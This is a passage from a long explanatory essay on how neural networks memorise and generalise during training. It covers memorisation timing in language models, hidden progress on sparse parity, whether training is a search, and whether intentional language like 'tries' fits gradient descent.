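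Pythia's pretraining used batches of 1,024, which would leave even less memorised, because each passage contributes a smaller share of the gradient in a larger batch. In Favero and colleagues' experiments, batch size did not affect the onset of memorisation because models trained with larger batches also saw each example more often. A single exposure provides no repetition to offset the smaller share. The test may even overstate memorisation, since it restarted the optimiser, which Huang and colleagues note gives the first few batches too much influence.

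They also looked at rare sequences that the 6.9-billion-weight model seemed to have memorised. Of these, 54% followed templates, 21% were variants of other text, 17% continued a pattern such as a numbered list, and 8% combined common phrases. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it. This fits the arithmetic on Eichin and colleagues' rare sequences.

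Memorisation depended on both repetition and the quality of the model. Huang and colleagues inserted passages repeatedly into training from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches after the same number of copies, even when the tokens were shuffled. Ordinary passages were generally easier to memorise than shuffled ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models memorised mainly where their general knowledge failed.

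To see how a model recites memorised text, researchers patched activations from its run on random text into its run on the prompt. Only some of the recited tokens changed. The model seems to produce the others by ordinary prediction, so a better language model has less to memorise.

### Does it matter when a passage appears?

With a single pass, researchers can compare passages that a model met at different points in the same run. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, did this with a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Let $Y_c(g)$ be the average log-probability that checkpoint $c$ gives to text the model trained on at step $g$, and $Y_c(\infty)$ the same for held-out text. Their estimate of memorisation is

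$$\big[Y_c(g)-Y_{g-1}(g)\big]-\big[Y_c(\infty)-Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big]$$

If the figure rises by 8 for the trained text and by 5 for held-out text over the same steps, training on the text itself accounts for the remaining 3. Subtracting the held-out rise removes the general improvement that makes early separation in Pythia hard to interpret, but it gives averages for groups of text instead of scores for individual passages.

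Lesci and colleagues measured the gain from training on about 14,000 sequences from the first pass through the data. The immediate gain from training on a passage was larger early in the run than late. But by the end of the pass, many of the earlier groups of sequences had no detectable gain left, and the most recent groups had the largest. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both findings. When it is high, each update records a passage strongly but also overwrites more of what the model learned from older ones. Updates are smaller near the end of the run, so they have less of both effects.

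The 2023 Pythia paper predicted that models would memorise more of the text they saw later in training, but found no effect of order. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in measures and statistics. In *Hubble*, models that received inserted text only early in training scored lower on it at the end than models that received it only late, which supports Lesci and colleagues.

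Leybzon and Kervadec (2024) counted exact recitations in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* and found that memorisation rates were high early and at the very end of training, and lowest in the middle. Models kept most of the examples they had memorised early. Leybzon and Kervadec therefore tentatively recommend placing sensitive text in the middle of training, whereas Lesci and colleagues recommend placing it early. The recommendations may differ because counting recitations gives more weight to frequent and predictable text than averaging over all text does.

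A model can also forget a passage and later memorise it again. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses and found that models forgot some of them throughout training. Some of the forgotten addresses became extractable again when later training text shared token sequences with them.

Models may also get better at memorising as training goes on, at least for a while. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that models absorb text best about 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. They suggest that a very early model may not yet represent language well enough to store a passage. Huang and colleagues also found that very early checkpoints memorise poorly. But their three checkpoints were at about 1%, 7% and 56% of the run, so they could easily have missed a peak between the last two.

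### How the objective and the measure change the answer

All of these models learned to predict every token from the ones before it. Changing that objective can nearly eliminate recitation. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion weights that were trained with a "Goldfish" loss. This loss omits some of the tokens in a passage, so the model does not learn to predict them from that passage. A rule based on the preceding 50 tokens determines which tokens to omit, so the same ones are left out of every exact copy of a passage.

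Both models saw excerpts from books up to 128 times but reproduced them no better than excerpts from unrelated books. The exceptions were famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also occur elsewhere in the data with different line breaks. The line breaks change which tokens the rule hides, so a model can learn the whole passage from several versions. Among the most strongly memorised excerpts, those from the first 9 trillion tokens of training scored higher than later ones. This reverses the usual order effect, but the two sets of books may have differed in difficulty.

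von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, compared ordinary training with a version in which the model often learns to fill a gap from the text on both sides. They repeated book excerpts 1 to 128 times. With ordinary training, memorisation of 32-token passages rose quickly and then slowed, while with gap-filling it started lower but kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of copies. At 128 copies, gap-filling had overtaken. For longer passages it needed more copies to do so, and a looser measure of overlap favoured it overall. Which objective appears to memorise sooner therefore depends on the length of passage and the strictness of the test.

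Some measures of memorisation capture something closer to learning a shared pattern. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found three phases in how a model's internal activations spread out: they collapse onto a few directions, expand into many, then concentrate again. What Li and colleagues call memorisation peaks late in the second phase, while answers to factual questions improve mainly in the third. They measure memorisation by how closely the model's probabilities follow the frequencies of phrases in the training data, and in 89% of cases the matching context was at most five tokens long. A model can learn such frequencies without depending on any particular passage.

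### Is memorisation late in language models?

Pretraining has no single step at which a language model switches from learning general patterns to memorising individual examples, because new passages keep arriving. The model can reproduce frequent passages exactly while it is still improving at almost everything else, so "late" is a poor description of when memorisation happens across pretraining as a whole. Most passages are never memorised well enough to be reproduced exactly, however long the run.

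The order found in the small experiments may still hold for a single passage. A model that already predicts most of the passage's tokens needs fewer copies to learn the rest, which is why Huang and colleagues' later checkpoints did better. In the synthetic biographies, the model similarly learned how common each attribute was before it learned who had it. But a model can go through this process in the first tenth of a run for a frequent passage, and near the end or never for a rare one. The number of copies and the gaps between them therefore predict when a model will recite a passage better than the training step does.

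## Is training a search?

People often describe training as a search, and the fallback explanation relies on this idea when it says that training looks for a rule first. But "search" has at least six meanings in this debate, and they lead to different expectations about a plateau.

| Sense of "search" | What to expect during a plateau |
|---|---|
| Local descent on the loss | The weights move slightly downhill at each step, so part of the solution grows even if the loss barely falls |
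| Blind trial | Nothing useful accumulates, and every step has the same small chance of hitting on the solution |
| Sampling from the functions that fit the data | No prediction, because this concerns which function the network ends with |
| A race among subnetworks | One of the subnetworks present at the start pulls ahead, and larger networks finish sooner because they have more entrants |
| Search over programs | Training tests candidate rules, or assembles one from parts |
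| Search inside the trained network | No prediction, because the network compares options when it answers, not when it trains |

Training is by definition a search in the sense of local descent, because that is what the training program does. The dispute is over whether it is also a search in any of the other senses.

### A task with no partial credit

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that seems to require blind trial and error. An input is a list of $n$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and its label is the product of the numbers at $k$ fixed positions, which the network has to find. With $n$ = 50 and $k$ = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

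In a task called sparse parity, each input is 1 or −1 and the label is the product of a few of them, so it depends on whether the number of −1s among those few is odd or even. A nearly correct guess about which inputs matter gives no hint that it is close. If the label is the product of inputs 3, 17 and 40, the product of inputs 3, 17 and 41 matches it half the time, as a coin toss would.

Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 10 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons with unusual response functions, and several other designs. They drew new random examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. They tried 10, 20 and 30 inputs with $k$ from 2 to 4, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. At the best of four learning rates, at least a fifth of the runs in every combination reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Small transformers also learned the task,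 though less reliably.

For most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. On small tasks, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with a larger power for larger $k$. A blind search over all possible weights or all subsets of the inputs would take time exponential in $n$. But a blind search over only the subsets of size $k$ would also take about $n^k$ trials, so the scaling alone does not show whether training is a blind search.

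### How the gradient finds the right inputs

Barak and colleagues argue that SGD doesn't "stumble in the dark" on this task, because the gradient favours the right inputs from the first step. The simplest case is a single neuron that outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and training rewards agreement between its output and the label $y$. The average push on weight $i$ is

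$$g_i = \text{average of } y\,x_i \text{ over all inputs, counting it as 0 when } \sum_j x_j < 0$$

If input $i$ is one of the $k$ relevant ones, $x_i$ appears twice in $y\,x_i$ and cancels, leaving a product of $k-1$ inputs. If it is irrelevant, $y\,x_i$ is a product of $k+1$ inputs. The sign of the sum correlates weakly with the shorter product and even more weakly with the longer one. With $n = 31$ and $k = 4$, the average push has size 0.0025 for a relevant weight and 0.0003 for an irrelevant one.

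A single example's push has a typical size of about 0.7, so the signal is too small to detect at first. But the sum of consistent pushes grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the sum of random pushes grows only with the square root of that number. If the weights stayed near their starting values, the signal would equal the noise after about 80,000 examples and be four times as large as the noise after 1.3 million.

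This explains how a network can make progress, but not why the progress stays hidden for so long. For that, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that splits the inputs into $k$ groups, each containing one relevant input. It computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. With $k$ = 3 and all weights starting at 1, the irrelevant weights stay fixed on average, while each relevant weight $v$ follows

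$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2, \qquad v = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

The weight becomes infinite at $t = 1$ because the loss in this analysis has no minimum. With 10,000 inputs in each group, the error changes as follows.

| Time $t$ | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 49.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34.1% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 6.5% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.1% |

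The relevant weight grows tenfold before the error visibly changes, because 9,999 irrelevant inputs still mask its effect. As in the two-weight model of a saddle point, each factor's growth depends on the others, but with three factors the growth is faster than exponential.

In real networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the furthest that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew during the plateau in a way that random drift would not produce. When very wide networks of one type were trained with large batches, their error fell steadily from the start, with no plateau. Networks also identified the right inputs when 49% of the labels were flipped at random, so they cannot be imitating the standard fast algebraic method for parity, which needs clean labels.

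The proofs cover fewer cases than the experiments. The theorem for ordinary two-layer networks requires very large batches and special starting weights, but the experiments succeeded even with batches of one example.

### The waiting-time test

Blind trial and accumulated progress can produce the same training curve, but their waiting times differ over many runs. If each step succeeds with a fixed chance $p$, then

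$$\text{mean} = \frac1p, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{p}$$

For small $p$ the two are almost equal. The time a run has already waited also doesn't affect how much longer it will take. With $p$ = 1/20,000, a run that has failed for 50,000 steps still needs another 20,000 on average. Nearly 10% of runs succeed within the first 2,000 steps.

Now suppose the solution needs 100 small advances, each taking an average of 200 steps. The mean is again 20,000 steps, but the standard deviation is only 2,000 if the waits are independent. A run that has made 90 advances has about 2,000 steps left, and almost no run finishes in the first 2,000.

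Barak and colleagues plotted convergence times for a million training runs. They found no successes near the start, where random search would produce the most. If each run had the same chance of converging at every step, as in random search, about 95,000 runs would have finished within the first tenth of the mean convergence time.

The standard deviation alone could mislead, because some runs took very long and unlucky starting weights can spread out convergence times even when every run makes steady progress. When Barak and colleagues repeated training from the same starting weights with different random examples, the convergence times were similar. Most of the variation therefore came from the starting weights. If training were a blind search driven by SGD noise, the variation should come mostly from the examples.

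These results also count against some searches that are not memoryless. A program that tried all 19,600 sets in order would get closer to success with every failure, and the standard deviation of its finishing time would be about 58% of the mean. But it would still finish in less than a tenth of the mean time in 5% of runs.

A more direct test would be to restart many runs from one checkpoint late in the plateau, each with new random batches. If these runs took as long to leave the plateau as runs from the original starting weights, the earlier training would have made no progress. In grokking, Nanda and colleagues' progress measures suggest that the restarted runs would take less time.

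### A race among subnetworks

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's 2018 lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could learn the task about as well as the whole network if trained alone. Some people take this to mean that training is a race among subnetworks present from the start. On this view, a wider network should be more likely to contain a subnetwork that learns quickly, because it has more of them.

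Barak and colleagues tested the effect of width on parity tasks with 30 to 50 inputs, using networks of up to three million neurons. If $r$ independent subnetworks were each guessing blindly, the average wait for a solution would fall by a factor of $r$. But convergence times levelled off at large widths, as one would expect if each subnetwork has to build up its solution step by step. For example, if the individual waits had a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, the fastest of 100 subnetworks would typically finish only about 25% early.

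Greater width reduced the number of very long waits, presumably because a wide network is less likely to have only unlucky neurons. Different neurons also learned the relevant inputs at different times, which can give the training curve several steps. There may therefore be a mild race among neurons with slightly different starting weights, but even the fastest neuron still has to learn the solution. The hypothesis could still be true, because it is about what a subnetwork can learn and does not require extra subnetworks to speed up training.

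### Waiting for noise to push the network out

A network could also be stuck where every small move raises the loss. Gradient descent without noise would stay there, but random variation between batches might eventually push the network out. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose this escape as a mechanism for grokking.

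They use a law from chemistry that relates the time to cross an energy barrier to temperature:

$$\ln \tau = \ln \tau_0 + \frac{\Delta E}{T}, \qquad T \propto \frac{\eta}{B}$$

Here $\tau$ is the average escape time, $\Delta E$ is the height of the barrier, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the batch size. If the barrier is five times $T$, halving the learning rate multiplies the escape time by $e^5 \approx 148$. For ordinary descent with small steps, halving the learning rate would only double the time.

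Ersoy and Wiesner trained three-layer linear networks with 170 weights on data with two features to learn. A penalty on large weights created a barrier between solutions that used one feature and solutions that used both. A network that started out using only one feature continued to do so for about 5,500 epochs before it suddenly learned the other. When they varied the learning rate, the escape times fitted the law closely. With only 25 training examples, the same kind of trap also produced a gap between training and test error that lasted about 1,500 epochs and then narrowed abruptly.

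The evidence that this happens in ordinary grokking is much weaker. Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately trapped the networks by starting them from checkpoints trained with a stronger penalty. A network with random starting weights learned both features in about ten epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner report similar transitions in nonlinear networks, but these occur when the penalty changes, so they are not yet evidence that noise ends the plateau in a normal run.

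Nanda and colleagues' transformer grokked even though it used the whole training set at every step, so there was no variation between batches to push it over a barrier. This is a counterexample to a general version of the theory. Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suggest that "grokking" may cover several different phenomena. If a network really is trapped, noise-driven escape would be close to blind trial, because the chance of escape would stay about the same however long the network had been trapped. To help show which mechanism is at work, researchers could apply the waiting-time test to ordinary grokking runs and check whether the delay grows exponentially as the learning rate falls.

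### Which solution, rather than when

Another line of work compares training to drawing random weights until some setting fits the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether the two methods tend to arrive at the same functions. For a function $f$ that fits the training set $S$, random drawing ends at $f$ with probability

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

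where $P(f)$ is the chance that random weights produce $f$, and $P(S)$ is the chance that they fit the training set in any way. If random weights produce one fitting function once in a million draws and another once in a billion, random drawing will choose the first 1,000 times as often.

To measure the corresponding probabilities for SGD, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. The tasks were two-class classification of digit images, clothing images, film reviews and other data. They counted two networks as computing the same function if the networks gave the same answers on a chosen test set. They estimated the probabilities for random drawing with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

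The two sets of probabilities correlated closely for SGD and several other optimisers. Random drawing strongly favoured simple functions with low test error, and probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards such functions comes mainly from the network's architecture, with smaller effects from the optimiser and its settings. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), found a similar match for two variants of SGD on a small logical task.

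In 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported finding networks that generalise by guessing weights at random, in *Loss landscapes are all you need*. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, provide a theorem that helps explain how this is possible. Suppose a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can reproduce the correct labels. Take a larger network, of width $W$ and depth $D$, and choose its weights at random from all the settings that fit $n$ training examples. With high probability, its error on new inputs is at most of order

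$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. A large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, so settings that generalise far outnumber those that fit the data and generalise badly.

Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets with some corrupted labels. The randomly chosen network must fit the wrong labels too, and it can still do well on new inputs. This procedure has no order of learning, since one draw supplies both the rule and its exceptions. Finding both in a trained network is therefore not evidence that training found the rule first. But the bound becomes uninformative once the share of wrong labels reaches about $1/W$ for a network $W$ neurons wide, or one label in 1,000 at a width of 1,000.

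None of this work explains when a network learns. Drawing weights at random takes $1/P(S)$ attempts on average to fit the training set $S$. If random weights got each of 100 two-class labels right with an independent 50% chance, it would take $2^{100}$ attempts, or about $10^{30}$. A bias towards simple functions reduces this number when the labels are simple, but Madhow and Wang still describe their random learner as infeasible to implement. SGD can fit such a training set quickly, so it must find similar functions in a different way.

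Mingard and colleagues also stopped most runs at the first epoch with no training errors. In grokking, stopping then would record the function the network computes while it is still memorising and miss the one it computes later. So the function that training finds can depend on when one stops.

### Searching over programs

*Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, an introductory post on the blog Cold Takes, describes machine learning as "searching over computer programs" instead of writing one. This is harmless as an analogy, because every setting of the weights defines a program of sorts. Some participants in online forums go further and argue that deep learning works because it performs a practical version of program synthesis, finding short algorithms built from reusable parts.

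Supporters' best evidence comes from inside trained networks. The transformer that learned modular addition used a recognisable trigonometric method, and some image networks detect cars by combining detectors for wheels and windows. Supporters also point to the random-label experiments. A fairly short program can predict the true labels of real images, whereas random labels require something like a lookup table, so a search that favours short programs would generalise from the true labels and memorise the random ones.

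Most supporters expect gradient descent to build programs gradually rather than test them one by one. They accept that nobody has properly defined what counts as a program in a space of continuous weights. Furman, a supporter, agrees that the map from weights to functions strongly favours simple functions. That brings the argument close to Mingard and colleagues' results about the solution that training reaches.

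One critic with a background in program synthesis objected that the term already covers explicit methods, including brute-force enumeration, and that learning a program may just be fitting a complicated curve. Supporters reply that the claim has content because polynomial regression, for example, does not build algorithms from reusable parts. This reply is fair, but it only defends a claim about what networks learn. The random-label argument doesn't establish how they learn it either. Random labels provide no shared direction for the gradients to reinforce, so the rate explanation predicts the same contrast.

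A literal search over programs behaves differently from SGD training. *LLM-ERM* (2025) calculates that even a ten-character alphabet gives about $10^{20}$ candidate programs of 20 characters. Its method makes the search manageable by having a language model propose candidates, and it often recovers the correct rule on tasks where transformers trained with SGD fit the training data but don't generalise reliably. If SGD were an efficient search for short programs, we would not expect it to miss those rules.

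On sparse parity, a search that scored candidate rules by their accuracy would learn nothing from trying a wrong set of inputs. SGD makes progress because it can strengthen the weights on the right inputs before the network computes any useful rule. So on this task, at least, training does not work by choosing among rules that already do better than chance.

### Search inside the trained network

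A trained network might itself carry out a search when it answers a question. For instance, a network that plans routes could generate several, estimate the length of each and output the shortest. Some writers on AI alignment argue that training could favour such networks, because one general procedure can handle many situations that would otherwise each need a stored answer. Others reply that a network has a fixed number of layers in which to compare options, and that learned shortcuts could often produce the same behaviour.

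The answer depends largely on how broadly one defines search. Under a broad definition, Nanda and colleagues' transformer could count as searching because it scores all 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. An ordinary image classifier would then count too, since it does the same with its classes. A more useful definition would require the network to generate options and compare them against a goal that it represents internally. To show this, researchers would have to find the options and the comparison in the network's activations and change its choice by intervening on them, because behaviour alone can't establish it.

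Inner search would not explain late memorisation, even if a network performed it. The search would start again for each input and stop when the network gave its answer, while the training program would still determine how the weights changed. A search mechanism might take a long time to form, and the loss might fall when it did, but this could happen with any other missing component.

### What the word can support

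Training is a search if "search" means local descent. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, sampling is a good approximation of where training ends. Blind trial describes training on sparse parity poorly, though it may describe networks stuck behind a barrier. Program search describes some of the results of training better than it describes the process.

The fallback explanation requires more than any of these, because it assumes that training switches at some point from searching for the rule to memorising. Gradient descent has no such point, because it follows the same procedure before and after memorisation begins.

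## Does a network try to generalise before it memorises?

Gradient descent follows the same procedure throughout training, so a network does not change procedure when it starts to memorise. "The network tries to find the rule, gives up and memorises" is still a natural summary of many training curves, and it might be true in some other sense, depending on who or what is trying and how literally "tries" is meant.

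### Who or what is trying?

A separate program trains the network. Du and colleagues' transformer receives "3012+2473=" and outputs a score for each possible first digit. The training program then compares the scores with the label, 7143, and changes the weights. When the network computes the scores, nothing in its input reveals the label, so it cannot detect that the label differs from the correct sum.

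The optimiser adjusts the network to lower the training loss. This loss depends only on the training labels, and it gives a wrong label the same weight as a correct one. It does not include accuracy on new examples, and a memorised answer can lower it as well as a rule can. Weight decay also penalises large weights, which often favours the rule but can also eliminate it, as in Gning and Dohmatob's model.

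The people who choose the loss do want generalisation. The *Dive into Deep Learning* textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* calls optimisation "merely a means to an end", and the end is a model that works beyond its training set. Designers can make this more likely. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) finds that large networks can generalise well without early stopping if the data contain a prominent rule and the starting weights are small. The largest network tested, with 16,326 hidden units, easily fitted very noisy labels, but it generalised better than all the smaller ones when the labels were nearly free of noise.

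However, the designers don't abandon the rule partway through a run. Du and colleagues inserted the wrong labels before training began, to study how the network would memorise them.

### From order to preference

The sentence about trying also contains an argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. Training produces the rule's answers before the memorised ones.
2. If a process produces one result before another, it prefers the first.
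3. So training prefers rules to memorised answers.
4. A process that prefers rules turns to memorising only when the rule fails.
5. So training tries to find a rule and memorises when that fails.

The observation in step 1 holds in many experiments with wrong labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) cites four studies that report it. But the order is reversed in grokking and in Liu and Lu's arithmetic experiments. In slides for a 2025 conference, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues distinguish models that learn the true function and memorise only the leftover noise from models that rely more on memorising than on learning the function. Both kinds can reach zero training loss. If learning the rule first shows a preference for rules, then grokking must show a preference for memorising. Saying that the preference depends on the task only restates the order observed in each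 task.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a network prefers to generalise because it generalises first. When soil is shaken in a jar of water, the sand settles within a minute or so and the clay may take days, because they sink at different rates. The order of learning in the solvable model of late memorisation also depends only on rates. With the same optimiser and loss, the order reverses if the shared feature is weak enough.

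"Preference" can more defensibly mean the bias towards simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured. But that bias concerns the function a network has learned by the end of training. It doesn't cover the choice between following a rule and fitting a wrong label, because the rule doesn't fit the wrong label.

Step 4 requires the network to memorise because the rule failed. But in the solvable model the private weights start to grow before there is any rule that could fail, and in ungrokking memorisation replaces a rule that has not failed.

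### Literal intent

Even though the argument fails, something in training might still have a goal. To support a literal claim of intent, researchers would have to find an internal state that represents the desired result and that the system compares with its present situation. Changing that state should also change what the system does.

Plain SGD keeps no record of earlier solutions. It stores the current weights and a learning rate, and calculates a gradient at each step. Adam also stores running averages of past gradients, but these don't distinguish a rule from a memorised exception.

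A represented goal wouldn't have to resemble a human one. The philosophical paper *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that people can ascribe mental states to language models, as they already do to animals, without treating those states as equivalent to human ones. Even by that modest standard, SGD has no state that could count as wanting a rule.

### As-if intent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended ascribing goals to a system without first looking for them inside it. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three "stances" for predicting the moves of a chess computer. In the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its circuits. In the design stance, one assumes that the computer works as designed and predicts its move by following its program. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational player with information and goals, and predicts the move that such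 a player would choose.

Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical. The computer's opponent might take the intentional stance, its programmer the design stance, and its repairer the physical stance. The intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think the design is close to optimal and when prediction from the other stances is impractical.

Here is how the stances apply to the solvable model with 1,000 examples, 50 of them with flipped labels. The design stance appears twice because, as Dennett noted, one can take it at different levels of detail.

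| Stance | Assumption | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The computer's chips obey the laws of physics | The whole run in principle, but nothing usable in practice |
| Design, from the program | Each step moves the weights against the gradient | True classes first, then the flipped labels at $t \approx 642$ |
| Design, from the purpose | Training lowers the training loss | The model eventually gives the flipped labels |
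| Intentional | Training wants a rule and memorises only if the rule fails | True classes first, then the flipped labels at some later time |

The intentional stance predicts the right order here, but following the program also predicts the timing and the conditions under which the order reverses. Dennett's reason for using the intentional stance on a chess computer, that nothing else is practical, doesn't apply here. The reason is stronger for large networks, whose training nobody can solve by hand. But even for those networks, the intentional stance doesn't clearly predict how the delay depends on the amount of data. More examples might make the rule more convincing and postpone the "giving up", or the larger number of exceptions might bring it forward.

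In a later essay, *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers the objection that a lectern could be said to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. Dennett rejects it because it adds no predictive power. We already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

"Tries, then gives up" has the same weakness when someone applies it to a curve they have already seen. For a grokking curve, the same person could say that the network took the easy way out and later had an insight. Because such descriptions fit either order equally well, they don't predict whether a network will generalise or memorise first.

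Dennett is still fairly permissive, allowing that the intentional stance works at least a little for thermostats and even lightning. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who places himself in Dennett's camp, proposes a stricter criterion in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). Under his "unity condition", talk of goals is legitimate only when it unites behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common.

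Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The stimulus and the movement fully describe what it does, so saying "it wants food" adds nothing. Another animal might get food by many different movements, in response to many different signs. If these episodes have nothing in common except that they tend to get it food, the goal helps explain its behaviour. One can test for this by blocking the animal's usual means and checking whether it finds another way to get food.

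Random labels provide a test of this kind because they remove the rule. Zhang and colleagues showed that training still fits the labels. Training therefore reaches the same result by different means: a good fit to the training labels, whether or not that fit involves a rule.

It is doubtful that training passes Bennett's test even for the goal of a low loss. Ersoy and Wiesner's trapped networks stayed behind a barrier for thousands of epochs, although a better solution existed on the other side. A system that wanted a low loss and could vary its means would look for a way around the barrier. Noisy steps against the gradient are enough to explain both the progress and the getting stuck, much as one stimulus and one movement are enough to explain the tentacles' behaviour.

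### Shorthand for a mechanism

Many people who say that a network "tries" to do something are using the word as shorthand for a mechanism, and mean neither of these things. The shorthand is reasonable if they can replace it with the full account without changing any prediction, and if it makes some predictions easier to work out.

"The network learns the rule first and the exceptions later" meets this standard for Du and colleagues' addition task. It means that the shared parts of the solution grow faster and that the example-specific parts eventually outweigh them. "Gives up" does not meet the standard, because nothing in the mechanism corresponds to giving up. Du and colleagues' networks still used steps of the rule when they produced memorised answers. Liu and Lu also found the rule and the memorised answers entangled in transformers and in networks trained on MNIST.

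### The case for intentional language

The best argument for such language is that it can save a great deal of work. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argues that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary. Jessica's blog post *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (2026) quotes McCarthy's later view that anthropomorphism is useful "when it says something that cannot as conveniently be said some other way". McCarthy also thought we can't avoid saying a machine "is trying" when it may do something we don't know about in advance but can later explain by a goal.

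Engineers do get useful guesses by thinking of training as "wanting" a low loss. Suppose every photograph of a truck in a training set has the same watermark. Without calculating any gradients, an engineer who thinks this way will expect the network to use the watermark, and can then watch for a solution that the designers did not intend.

But the design stance supports the same warning if we remember that training lowers the loss in whatever way the data allow. *Making the "stance" explicit*, a forum post, makes this point about language models, arguing that saying a model "wants" to minimise prediction error adds nothing to the fact that it was trained to do so. The post also warns that training a system towards a goal does not show that the system has that goal.

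In a deeper reply, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss something real if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order. By analogy, even a complete account of a network's weights might miss a pattern that only intentional language captures.

Different networks and optimisers often learn shared regularities before exceptions, but we can describe this pattern without saying that a network tries to generalise. The claim that gradients from similar examples add up explains the pattern across all these networks without tracking each weight. It also explains why networks can learn weakly supported rules late.

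### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to this sort of language in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which criticised "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope a piece of code does. A passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023) imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so begs the question of whether it understands anything. McDermott recommends calling the loop "G0034" instead, then checking whether the researcher can still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the rationality site Read the Sequences, recounts the same test with other labels.

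With meaningless labels in place of the psychological verbs, the sentence becomes "the network G1s to find the rule, G2s and memorises". The evidence is that accuracy against the true answers rose and later fell, while accuracy against the wrong labels rose. This supports only a claim about order. "Memorise" also comes from human psychology, but it passes the test because researchers have tied it to measurements, such as Feldman's score. "Try" could pass too if someone defined it by a measurement and training met that definition.

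Watson (2019), in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people greatly overstate the similarity between neural networks and human thought. Watson describes networks as brittle, inefficient and myopic. One network labelled a panda as a gibbon after a little noise, invisible to a person, was added to the image. Networks could need very large numbers of examples where a child needs one, and another network became more confident that an image showed a face after the mouth and an eye were swapped. Some of this has dated, since current language models can often pick up a task from a few examples. But the panda example shows why saying that a network "found the rule" can mislead, because a person who had found a rule for recognising pandas would still recognise one after invisible noise was added.

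Watson accepts that human comparisons can help explain models to people with little technical background. Watson thinks the greater danger is in ethical judgement, where such language can obscure the responsibility of the people who hand decisions to machines. Watson was writing about uses such as credit scoring and criminal sentencing, but the concern also applies to memorisation. For example, saying that a network "gave up and memorised the patient's record" draws attention away from whoever put the record in the training data.

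Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common anthropomorphic language is in abstracts. They used a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it" in place of a term such as "the network". They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if a human pronoun fitted better in at least one sentence.

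Among about 159,000 abstracts of computer science preprints, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among those about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In a separate collection of papers on language technology, it rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022.

These figures show a trend in style, but they aren't counts of "tries" or "gives up", and they aren't evidence that the language misled anyone. An abstract with more sentences is also more likely to be counted as anthropomorphic. Anthropomorphic sentences are difficult to detect automatically. In *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to find them, and it reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of only 0.564, where 1 is perfect. They also found that human judgements of anthropomorphism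 were associated with words as ordinary as "learn" and "predict", which the field could hardly do without.

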